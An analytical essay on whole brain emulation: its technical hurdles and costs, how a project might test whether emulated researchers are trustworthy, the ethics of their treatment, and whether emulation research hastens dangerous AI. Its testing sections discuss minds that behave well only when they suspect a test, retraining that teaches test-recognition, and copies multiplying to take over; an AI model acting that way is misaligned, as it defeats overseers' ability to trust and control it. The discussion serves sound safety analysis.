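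Predicting activity without understanding its causes also requires a lot of data. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Based on how the error fell as they added data, they estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

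The only realistic plan for emulating the human brain is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then infer the behaviour of human neurons from their structure. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. The first good test may come from a zebrafish larva. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected its connectome to be ready in 2026.

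### Why learning is harder to copy than firing

The connection strengths in the equations above never change. A person emulated this way might be able to finish a sentence, but she would not remember the conversation the next day. She would be useless for the research plan, which depends on emulated people learning for years or centuries. The functional model therefore also needs update rules, which describe how connections and cells change over minutes to weeks.

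A well-known update rule applies when one neuron fires shortly before another that it connects to:

new *w* = old *w* + *A* × e^(−Δ*t*/*T*)

The connection gets stronger, especially when the delay Δ*t* between the two spikes is short. *A* sets the size of the change, and *T* sets how quickly the effect fades as the delay increases. If the neurons fire in the opposite order, the connection gets weaker. Rules like this describe what happens when researchers stimulate neurons in particular patterns in a laboratory. They may not describe how connections change in everyday life, when sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what a person remembers. Those influences work through gene activation and the production of new proteins, which the rule leaves out.

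Researchers can check a firing model against a recording within seconds. To check an update rule, they would have to observe the same synapses in detail before and after a change that takes hours or days. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a connectome to a satellite photograph of the Earth and say the field needs a video. Current methods largely cannot track such changes reliably. Those that show the molecular details destroy the tissue, while microscopes that work on living animals can return to the same spot but show much less detail.

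Small mistakes in an update rule can also build up over time. If a rule strengthened certain connections by an extra 0.1% every hour, nobody would notice during a short test. After a thousand hours, or about six weeks, the connections would be 2.7 times as strong as they should be, unless another process in the model corrected them. Real brains have processes that keep activity within limits, but these are update rules too, and a model could get them wrong. Such errors might leave an emulated person talking normally while her character slowly changed.

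One way to learn the rules would be to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate each dish differently, and preserve it after a chosen time to see what changed. Each dish would supply one example of how a neuron of a certain type, in a certain state, responds to a certain input. Researchers could not use more money to rush the work, because the neurons take weeks or months to mature. If each example cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. The number needed depends on how much the rules vary with the type of neuron and its surroundings, which nobody knows. Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule would reveal every intermediate step, but would need an enormous amount of computing.

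People's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which that wiring changes. If so, scientists would have to work out most of the rules only once and could then use them for everyone, adjusting for each person's genes.

### Giving the model a body

An emulated brain without input would not behave like the original, so it also needs senses, muscles and surroundings. To emulate a person, the designers would have to turn simulated sights and sounds into the right nerve signals, turn nerve signals back into speech or movement, and supply the hormones that the person's body would have produced. Giving the emulation a body also provides a good test of the model, since the designers can compare its behavior with the original animal's.

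Worm simulations have come furthest in this respect. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulation in which the neurons moved the body, but the body sent no signals back. In 2024 a Chinese model called BAAIWorm added this feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, together with 96 muscles and a body that moves through simulated fluid. The virtual worm's only behaviour is to sense food and approach it in a realistic zigzag. Its makers chose synapse strengths that reproduce the overall pattern of activity in real worms, instead of using measured strengths.

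Critics of emulation often ask why nobody has emulated a complete worm, forty years after its connectome was mapped. Schons answers that neural activity in worms is unusually difficult to record. A crawling worm's head swings by almost twice its own width every second, and no current software can track the neurons as the body twists. This explains the delay and means that a fish or a fly might be emulated first. But it gives little reason for optimism about human emulation, because human neurons are even less accessible.

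In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model built from the real wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain. When they sent artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread through the connectome, the neurons that control feeding responded much as they do in real flies. The model also reproduced part of the grooming circuit. These results show that wiring and a simple neuron model can be enough to predict what a circuit does. However, the researchers silenced most of the brain so that it would not interfere, and the virtual fly couldn't fly, court or learn.

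No one has mapped the complete connectome of a mammal, so no comparable model of a mammal exists. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but it had to guess the wiring by placing connections where model neurons came close together. Critics objected that a simulated brain with realistic statistics is not the same as a real brain. The Allen Institute built a smaller model of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons, and tuned it to recordings from the same region. Some of the model's predictions about the wiring later proved correct.

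### The simulation with 86 billion neurons

In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. They used about 14,000 graphics chips, and the model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, which takes about ten hours at the slowest speed.

The number of neurons was realistic, but the wiring was not. The team based the wiring on scans of one author's brain, which divided it into boxes three millimetres on each side. A human brain contains about 44,000 such boxes, each with an average of two million neurons. The scans provided estimates of how strongly the boxes were connected, and the program used these as probabilities to assign connections between individual neurons. To save memory, the team gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons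 says is five to ten times too few.

The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. The match was very close in the regions that received the input and fairly good across the cortex, with a correlation of 0.75. The model also predicted moderately well how people would rate the pictures emotionally. But this kind of scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a great many different networks could have matched it equally well. The experiment is good evidence that a computer can handle a network of this size, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network resembles the author's brain.

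### The computer for one emulated person

The Fudan simulation was slow mainly because its chips spent so much time waiting for messages from one another. Memory is the other main limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse simulation takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes, including its connections. Applying this to a human brain gives

86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

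Schons arrives at a similar range of 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips. The sources agree much less about how fast the chips must calculate. For a mouse, the 2025 report gives about 0.1 petaflops, or 10^14 operations a second, while Schons gives 5 to 10 petaflops. The disagreement makes little difference to the number of chips if memory runs out first.

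An emulation that could learn would need more memory, because each synapse would have to keep a record of its recent activity as well as its current strength. Suppose this raises the total to between 3 and 5 petabytes. A widely used type of chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulated person would need

3 to 5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 to 62,500 chips

The largest recent chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, which reduces the number needed to between about 10,000 and 17,000. Leaving out the weakest synapses would reduce it further, though nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave normally without them. If the smaller chips rented for $2 an hour each, emulating one person on 50,000 of them would cost $100,000 an hour.

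Running her faster would be even harder. Detailed simulations usually advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond. At a thousand times normal speed, the computer would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. A cluster with tens of thousands of chips is larger than that. The chips need not exchange messages at every step, because signals between distant neurons in a real brain often take a millisecond or more. That would still leave only about a microsecond for each exchange, roughly as long as one message takes on a fast network today. On hardware like this, a modest speed-up is plausible, but the thousandfold speed in Salamon's calculation is not. Special-purpose chips that store each neuron's data beside its processor might do much better.

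### What it would cost, and who would result

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects with small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring the total below a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron, a further ten-thousandfold reduction.

Assuming software takes over the checking, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human one about $100 billion, with later human brains costing tens of billions each. He gets the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by roughly a thousand. For a complete human emulation, including the model, he suggests tens of billions of dollars, apparently expecting mapping to become much cheaper before anyone starts. He warns that the costs could easily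 be ten times higher. He thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt at emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish. Such an attempt would also be the cheapest way to find out which measurements matter.

None of these estimates covers a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulation to have no one's memories or personality and to combine data from many people, because no single person is likely to provide enough. It could be very useful in medicine and neuroscience, but the research plan requires copies of particular people. Each copy would require an almost complete scan of that person's brain, and software would have to fill any gaps in the scan with what is typical of other people.

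## How could anyone know that an emulated person is safe to rely on?

Suppose that a project has scanned a volunteer it trusts and started the copy. She recognises a photograph of her husband, tells a story from her childhood and asks what year it is. Before the project hands her research on which everyone's future may depend, it needs good reason to believe that:

- she still has the original's values;
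- she will stay sane while thinking much faster than the people she used to know, possibly with only other copies for company;
- she will go on caring about the same things after she, or anyone else, has altered her mind;
- power will not corrupt her.

A pleasant first conversation with an emulated person is some evidence that her values have survived, but almost no evidence of how she will handle running faster, being able to modify herself, or having power.

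### Thirty seconds and thirty days

What a person says in the next half minute depends mostly on the connections already in her brain. A scan records those connections, so an emulation could get that half minute right even if its makers knew nothing about learning. What she says next month also depends on the update rules, which determine how experience changes the connections. An emulation with the right connections but the wrong update rules would start out like the person who was scanned and gradually turn into someone else.

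The project couldn't detect a defect in how the emulated woman learns by comparing her with the original, who died in the scanning. A change in her wouldn't prove that anything was wrong either, because even two perfect copies would become different if one spent a month in a laboratory and the other at home. The project would have to tell an ordinary change of mind from a defect in learning. Families face a similar question when a relative changes after a stroke, and they often disagree about the answer.

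Testing emulated animals could partly get around this problem. A laboratory could emulate a hundred mice, teach the emulations and a hundred ordinary mice the same maze, and compare how quickly each group learns, forgets and recovers from a fright. If the groups matched for months, there would be some reason to trust the update rules. Monkeys would be a closer test. But a maze wouldn't reveal a defect that affected only the slow revision of beliefs and loyalties, which matters most in a person.

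At five times normal speed, testing an emulated person over one subjective decade would take two years, which is half of the four-year lead in Salamon's example.

The best available comparison for judging how much a small error in an emulation would matter is with drugs and genes, which can alter the chemistry of learning while leaving most of the brain's wiring unchanged. Benzodiazepines, the sedatives that include Valium, make it harder to form new memories but mostly spare old ones, much as a faulty update rule in an emulation might. Antidepressants that act on serotonin can change how people respond to emotional events, and some placebo-controlled trials have found changes in personality as well as mood.

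The genetic evidence is weaker. A popular example is a common variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. The variant changes a single amino acid, and early studies linked it to performance on tests of mental flexibility. Even in those studies, it explained only a few per cent of the differences between people's scores. When researchers later pooled many studies, the effect on most tests was tiny or absent.

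Normal conversation is poor evidence of normal character, in a patient or in an emulation. People who lose brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still talk and reason, and an emulation with a good deal of damage might too. But injury to the frontal lobes can make someone reckless or callous while leaving her fluent.

The comparison with drugs is mildly reassuring about small errors, because most people who take an antidepressant for years keep their friends and their principles. It is a poor guide to large errors, because a living brain has many ways to compensate for a drug's effects, and regulators have kept the most damaging drugs off the market. A software error needn't resemble the effect of any drug, and it could put the emulation into a state that no living brain can enter.

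### When machine learning fills the gaps

If engineers couldn't work out an update rule from biology, they might train a neural network to stand in for it. They could put the network in the emulated person's memory system and adjust it until she could learn a list of names, find her way around a new building and remember yesterday's meeting.

Memory performance is easy to score, but many mechanisms would score well, and most of them would be unlike human memory. Each round of training on that score would make the emulation more capable without pushing her to be more human. Suppose that people forgive insults partly because the memory fades, and that the trained replacement's memories don't fade. The emulation would do better on memory tests than the volunteer ever did, but she might also become vindictive.

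The project could instead reward the network for making the emulation behave like the volunteer, using diaries and video from her life. That is a better target, but it has the usual weakness of imitation, because those records don't cover how she would behave if she were emulated at high speed and had as much power as a government.

The danger depends on how much freedom the trained part has. A program that estimates a protein's position from the shape of the surrounding tissue can only go wrong within limits set by biology, but a network that takes over learning throughout the brain could change the emulated person in any way. A careful project would track which parts of her were measured and which were trained, and would trust her less the more it had to invent of how she learns.

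### Speed, company and self-modification

At a thousand times normal speed, an emulated person would live through 11 months while her supervisor slept for eight hours. Her main companions would therefore be other emulations running at her speed, and her supervisor would mostly read reports of what had already happened.

No experiment shows what centuries of running as an emulation would do to someone. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation, Emma, whose performance drops drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. The drop is a stipulation, but a sensible one, since human memory evolved to serve a single lifetime. An emulation that wanted to run for longer would probably need alterations.

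Shulman expects people to experiment with software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic differences. He thinks most would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Competitors would feel pressure to adopt those few, even if they also raised the risk of insanity or altered values. He warns that, over time, this could produce a population that earlier generations would consider worthless.

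A person could also slide there by choice. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but he might accept one that made him much cleverer and slightly less patient. The resulting Gandhi would decide about the next pill. Values don't come in percentages, but if they did, and each change preserved 99% of them, a hundred changes would preserve

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

To prevent this, the project could restart an unmodified copy before every alteration and ask her whether she approves of the resulting person. She would compare each version with herself instead of with the previous one, so small losses couldn't add up unnoticed. But she would soon have to judge minds cleverer than hers that could probably persuade her, which is close to the position that biological people are in with AI.

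Or the project could forbid self-modification. In the story, Emma's makers go further and give her an aversion to copying herself or reflecting on her own values. An emulated tax clerk might still do her job well with that aversion, but an emulated safety researcher could not, because her work is to think hard about what people value and why.

### A thousand people who check one another

The 2010 essay on LessWrong that favoured emulation proposed copying a thousand people, so that the decent ones could restrain the rest. Nobody knows how many carefully chosen people would turn dangerous in that position. Assume, for illustration, that it is 1%, and compare a thousand different people with a thousand copies of one person:

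| | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous people | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one is dangerous | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that most are dangerous | practically zero | 1% |

A thousand copies of one emulated person would include as many dangerous individuals, on average, as a thousand different people, but the risks are very different. Among a thousand different people, some would almost certainly be dangerous, and the safe ones would almost certainly outnumber them. If the copies don't diverge much, they would either all be safe or all be dangerous.

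The better choice depends on how many people it would take to do serious harm. A thousand different people would be an excellent choice if it took a majority, but a terrible one if a single traitor could cause disaster, for instance by leaking the emulation files to a reckless rival. Even if it took a majority, a small group of emulations could easily become one by copying itself. Ten people who got hold of spare computers and doubled their number every hour would reach 1,280 in seven hours, outnumbering the other 990. Mutual checking only works if no small group can do this, so the project would need to secure the hardware before it could rely on a vote.

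Screening would help with either plan. Suppose 1% of candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. Of a thousand candidates, about 941 would pass, and on average one of them would be dangerous. Screening would therefore reduce the chance of picking a dangerous candidate from 1% to about 0.1%. These assumptions about the test are generous, since psychologists cannot try it out on people who have held this kind of power.

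The table also assumes that people become dangerous independently, but many of the likely causes would affect everyone at once. All of the emulations would run on the same software, with the same mistakes in its update rules, and all of them would have made the unusual choice to die in order to be copied. If there is a 5% chance that the process itself makes people dangerous, emulating a thousand people instead of one doesn't reduce that chance.

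Power might work the same way. Emulated people would share interests that conflict with everyone else's, such as getting more computers and ending supervision by biological humans. They might restrain a sociopath among themselves and still agree to take over.

Scanning a thousand people instead of a dozen would add very little safety. With eleven independent people at a 1% risk each, the chance of a dangerous majority is already below one in a billion, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from causes they share. A dozen would also be far cheaper, since a thousand scans would cost tens of trillions of dollars at Schons's estimate of tens of billions for each human brain after the first. A project short of money would be tempted to scan one person and copy her, and its safety would then depend entirely on whether she was safe to rely on.

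### Testing saved copies

A project could test an emulation more thoroughly than any employer has been able to test a person. Shulman lists exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the project starts each test from the same saved state, the copy won't remember the previous tests. Salamon suggested then putting the tested person into a very narrow role, and compared the result to the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. The arrangement as a whole might be predictable even if the individuals in it were not.

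The value of the tests depends on how much they vary. A copy that starts from the same state and receives exactly the same input will do the same thing every time, so the project learns no more from a thousand repetitions than from one. Suppose instead that the project stages 3,000 different temptations and the emulated person resists them all. If she gave in to one temptation in a thousand on average, she would have had only about a 5% chance of doing so. The project could be fairly confident that her rate is lower than that, provided that real temptations resemble the staged ones.

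But at a rate just below one in a thousand, a thousand copies who each faced one real temptation a day could still commit nearly one betrayal a day between them. If running her costs $100,000 an hour, 3,000 hour-long tests would cost $300 million, and showing that the rate is ten times lower would cost $3 billion.

The bigger difficulty is that the emulated person might guess she is being tested. A volunteer for this work would know that she was an emulation, and would probably have read about staged tests before she was emulated. If she seemed to have unguarded access to the internet, a loyal copy would leave it alone, but so would a disloyal copy that suspected a test. She would still have reasons to suspect one even if the testers erased her memory of earlier tests.

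In Bradley and Saad's story, a company called OpenMind tries to get around this by making Emma believe she has escaped, then offering her apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. If they do this often enough she will pass, but by then they may have produced either a loyal person or someone very good at recognising tests. The project could get better evidence from tests that it never uses to decide on adjustments. Knowing her motives would also help, but nobody can yet read them from neural activity.

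Her suspicion could be useful, since someone who can never be sure that an opportunity to misbehave is real always has a reason not to take it. Bradley and Saad mention that a developer might deliberately maintain this suspicion as a safeguard after releasing her. But an emulated researcher needs to trust the experimental results and letters that reach her from outside. If she thinks they may have been fabricated for another test, she may do her real work badly.

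### The case of Emma

Emma shows what a thorough programme of this kind might do to the person put through it. OpenMind builds her in about 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for several million subjective years before her mental states even resemble dreaming or psychosis, and for another million or so before she can think coherently. They then induce fear and stress whenever she has an unwelcome thought, and test her loyalty by arranging betrayals and bereavements. She does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good holiday, so they keep returning her to that moment. By her general release, she and her copies have gone through about ten billion subjective years of testing.

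Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They argue that each would be easy to commit while making such a mind safe, and that a developer must either avoid it or justify it. Until someone can, they think society should delay creating such minds. They don't claim that a real project would commit all ten wrongs, or that safe and decent treatment is impossible.

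OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if it gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the bad parts. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers won't pay extra for meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that a benefit cancels a wrong. Helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't make it acceptable to punch her. Most of the harm also falls on early versions that OpenMind deletes, who don't benefit from a later Emma's pleasant life.

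A company in a race could also argue that a rival would treat emulations even worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, their reasoning creates the race they use as an excuse. This is a good reply to a company that wants to sell office work, but it is less convincing against a project that believes unsafe AI is about to kill everyone. Such a project would be asking whether it may wrong some people to save all the others. Bradley and Saad set a very high bar for that, because so many past atrocities had the same justification.

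Perhaps the engineers could make Emma want to be used, but only through years of the treatment that her wishes are supposed to excuse. Philosophers have imagined a conscious probe that is created with the ambition to dive into the Sun to collect data, and does so joyfully, but Emma can't begin with such wishes. Her consent can't excuse the treatment either, because the process that produces it starts before she is able to give it.

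The research plan differs from Emma's story in three helpful ways. Emma begins as an average of thousands of brains, and most of her early suffering comes from the effort to turn that average into a working mind. A faithful copy of one person should work without millions of years of adjustment. The early research copies would also be too expensive to mistreat on that scale. One stage of Emma's testing fits ten million subjective years into two calendar years, which would take about five million copies running at normal speed. Finally, the volunteer exists before the project begins, so she can agree to it with full information.

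### What a volunteer can agree to

A volunteer could agree to tests that her copies would not recognise as tests, just as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Her consent would answer much of the complaint about deception and surveillance.

But a patient can leave a trial, while a project could undo an emulated person's refusal by restarting her from a saved state. Suppose it asks a new copy every Monday whether she is willing to work, and she always says yes. By Friday she has had enough and says no, so the project deletes her and starts the Monday copy again. It could collect a thousand sincere agreements this way without respecting any refusal. For consent to mean anything, the project would have to honor a copy's decision to stop when it later uses the saved state, or at least tell each new copy how earlier ones felt by Friday. Either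 rule would weaken the control that makes saved copies attractive.

Consent is even harder for flawed copies. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who used to simulate neural networks as a neuroscientist, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch them off. He compared the scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Koene (2025) also says that developing a working emulation raises ethical problems, including the discarding of imperfect emulations as developers select the best model.

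Engineers normally get complicated software to work by running it, finding the faults and trying again. With an emulation, each failed attempt might be a confused and frightened version of the same volunteer. Caring for one of them at $100,000 an hour would cost almost $900 million a year. The project would surely store her instead, hoping to restart her with better software. Sandberg was unsure whether this was permissible. Storage seems much better than deletion, since she feels nothing while stored and loses nothing permanently if someone restarts her. Bradley and Saad would question whether anyone can guarantee that she will be restarted.

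Some deletions are worse than others. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that death is bad partly because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. An emulated person who dies and is restored from a backup loses only what has happened since the backup. On this view, deleting a copy after an hour is something like an hour of amnesia, but deleting one who has spent ten years doing research and has her own friends and discoveries is much more like killing her. The research plan requires people who learn for years, so it would lead to the worse kind of deletion unless researchers stored every copy when her work ended.

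### If nobody knows whether she is conscious

Some philosophers think that consciousness requires living neurons, in which case an emulation might behave exactly like the volunteer and feel nothing. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1%. Even a 1% chance of ten billion subjective years equals, in expectation, a hundred million years of certain experience. They also offer a comparison that doesn't rely on multiplying small chances by huge numbers. It would be wrong to do something painful to a coma patient who is probably conscious, even if she later turned out not to be.

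The question would arise first with emulated animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should assume that it is cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. They could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Either measure works for many experiments, but would spoil a test of whether emulated mice recover from a fright as real ones do. Researchers need such tests before they can trust the update rules in an emulated person.

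Doubt about whether the copy is conscious doesn't give the project much of an excuse to deny her rights. The project would trust her with the future because her mind works as the volunteer's did, so it can hardly argue that she is too different from the volunteer to have rights.

### Who has power over her

Until an emulation escapes or takes over, humans hold all the power. As Sandberg has pointed out, anyone with access to the computer could erase, change or secretly copy her. People who worry that power will corrupt an emulation tend to think instead of what she might do to us.

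Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is wrong to put someone in that position. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but the child's body will contain a device that lets Balthasar alone alter its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks Balthasar can permissibly accept if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but not if they are all selfish and cruel. Real people fall in between, so whether it is permissible to create emulations depends on the institutions that restrain those in charge of them. He argues that several competing institutions are more likely to protect emulated people than one central authority.

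His answer is hard to combine with the plan for emulated researchers, which relies on a single project with a long lead and a strong interest in secrecy. An outside inspector could hear the copies' complaints and check that the project honours their refusals, but any inspector could also leak the files. Keeping inspectors out is risky for the project too, because a copy who discovers that her employers have lied to her and deleted her predecessors has a human reason to turn against them, even if the scan preserved the volunteer's values perfectly.

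## Would research towards emulation produce dangerous AI first?

Before a project can test an emulated person, it has to spend years learning how neurons compute and change. Other people with no interest in emulation could use that knowledge to build AI. If they finished first, the project would have helped dangerous AI arrive sooner, even though it was meant to make AI safe.

The fullest statement of this worry is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay apparently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026 or later. The author agrees with enthusiasts that an emulated person could increase her own intelligence and find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone, and thinks this would probably be worth the risk of giving her so much power. But the author argues that the research leading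 up to her would do harm, roughly estimating that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

### Parts come before the whole

Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron could count as a partial brain emulation, in the author's sense, if it captured part of what makes human brains so powerful. A partial emulation doesn't have to be able to talk or think.

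A whole emulation needs many such parts, and some are much harder to study than others. Some types of cell are rare, some regions lie deep in the brain, and some changes take days instead of milliseconds. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty parts, and that by a certain date researchers have a 90% chance of having mastered each one, independently of the others. The chance that they have mastered all twenty is

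0.9^20 ≈ 12%

but the chance that they have mastered at least fifteen is about 99%. The world would almost certainly have most of the parts, and probably no emulated person.

An emulation project needs the human version of every part, while an AI developer can take whichever parts work and use machine learning for the rest. Emulation researchers may well do the same when they get stuck, and the author thinks this would be especially harmful. It would make the emulated person less human, and it would also show AI developers how to turn an incomplete model of a brain into a capable machine.

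Salamon and Shulman pointed out in 2011 that emulation and brain-like AI share their main inputs, but this doesn't settle which would arrive first. According to the 2026 argument, brain-like AI usually will, because it needs less of the same knowledge. In about 2020, a LessWrong commenter predicted that during the decades in which scanning progressed from insects to monkeys to humans, people would train AI systems to imitate the scan data, much as they already trained them on text.

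The essay's author sees a precedent in AI safety research. Some researchers tried to understand AGI well enough to make it safe, and published ideas that helped others build more capable AI. Others avoided such ideas and learned too little to solve the problem. This history is disputable, because nobody knows how much later today's AI would have arrived without the safety researchers, but the argument about brains depends instead on how hard emulation is. The author guesses that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous parts any time soon. The author objects to projects that aim at emulation, because they would have to look for exactly those parts.

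### Can a project keep the parts to itself?

One way to avoid this risk is to do all the research inside a single large, secret project. The author doubts that anyone could keep secrets for as long as it would take to build the most complicated thing people have ever made. The scale of the work supports that doubt, since by one rough estimate, making the microscopes and processing the tissue for a one-year human scan would take 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak. Some of them would leave and take what they knew to other employers, and rivals would learn where to look from even a rumour that some method worked.

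A project might instead try to copy the brain without understanding it. If a machine could record every atom in a brain, the project could simulate the brain atom by atom and, if that failed, disband without publishing anything. But no such machine exists, and the author expects any realistic project to test small models, look for shortcuts and fill gaps with machine learning, all of which produce reusable parts. A method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which an AI developer could then train for another purpose.

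A commenter on the essay replied that copying might not teach anyone much, because developers can already inspect every number inside a language model and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. That is a fair point about theory, but developers would not need one to train a piece of cortex and see what it could do. Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion, thinks copying without understanding is impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors. If brains are similar, a project would have to work out which details to leave out to run an emulation at a useful speed, which would require understanding the brain.

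The project could also model the brain's electrical activity and leave out the rules by which the brain learns. Supporters say that thinking relies on fast electrical signals, and that the dangerous knowledge is about the slow chemistry of learning. The author answers that such an emulation might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, which would make it about as useful as the language models we already have.

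One reader hoped to combine many short-lived emulations, as Christiano's imagined person consults copies of herself. The author asked whether anyone would give even a 20% chance that emulations that each last 30 seconds, combined this way, could save the world within five years, and said the answer might settle the disagreement. The essay also concedes that a purely electrical model might be both easy and useful.

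Careful testing has the same drawback. A responsible project would emulate mice and monkeys before it risked emulating a person. A reader argued that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author fears that someone else would take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it like any other neural network. Nobody knows whether that would work, but it seems more likely to work with a chimpanzee, which would also be a better test before emulating a human. The animals that are most useful for testing might therefore also be the most useful to AI developers.

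### How much would AI developers gain?

AI developers have taken little from neuroscience so far. The essay's author agrees, and says this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer them much. Another commenter thought that leaks from emulation research would hardly matter, since AI companies can easily improve their systems without brain research.

The author replied that the case for emulation assumes the opposite. If an emulated person could do something decisive that existing AI cannot, then somebody has put that ability into a computer, and others could take it. If she could not, there would be little point in emulating her. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulated people for their intelligence. But she might be valuable because people had reason to trust her, even if AI systems were just as clever. The research that produced her might then give AI developers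 nothing they didn't already have, although she would have to compete with machines as able as she was.

A 2026 memo on LessWrong estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Its author doubts that emulation will help with AI risk.

The answer depends partly on the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. The memo lists twenty important advances in neural networks and counts two as strongly influenced by neuroscience, five as weakly influenced and thirteen as not influenced. The two strong cases are the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, from 1989. Some of the weak cases are doubtful. One learning method that people often link to dopamine appeared almost ten years before neuroscientists found the matching signal in the brain. The memo estimates an average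 of 3% for the years ahead, though its author thinks the most likely figure is zero.

The other part is how much neuroscience the money would buy. Relevant research costs perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's work. If each year of neuroscience brings AGI forward by 3% of a year, the result is

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

with a range from about 0.2 to 4 days. These inputs are rough. The memo's author says that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the appendix containing them, and the main text puts spending on basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year. Using that figure would raise the answer to about two days, which is still small.

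More importantly, the calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience. The essay's objection is that it isn't average, because it aims at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. The memo allows for a breakthrough by supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something worth five years of AI progress, which raises the 3% to 10%. But it divides the benefit evenly over all relevant neuroscience, so $100 million of research still advances AI by less than three days. If a project had even a 1% chance of making such a discovery itself, the expected advance would be 18 days.

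The budget is also a thousandth of the roughly $100 billion that Schons estimated a first human connectome would cost. For $100 billion, the same formula gives an advance of about 770 days, or just over two years. Returns would probably diminish well before that point, but the reassuring figure of one day is for a programme that would come nowhere near emulating a person.

### What Flourish changes

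Some investors evidently think that brain research can do more for AI than its record suggests. Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relays a Wired report from 4 June. About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, and the other backers include Alphabet's investment arm GV. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025 to develop AI that uses far less power than language models. The company says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

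Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. It will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers believe are key to processing information. The 2026 essay quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as hoping to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It wants to put a model that learns continuously onto consumer devices before then. The essay also mentions a group called Astera Neuro with a similar plan and funding.

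By the memo's estimate, $500 million would bring AGI forward by about four days. The investors are presumably hoping for more, but investors often lose money on speculative research, and so far they have funded only a plan. Still, they have created a well-funded company that would use partial results, such as a better model of the cortex. Such a company was only hypothetical in the essay. A company that wants continuous learning would be especially interested in update rules, which emulation needs and currently lacks.

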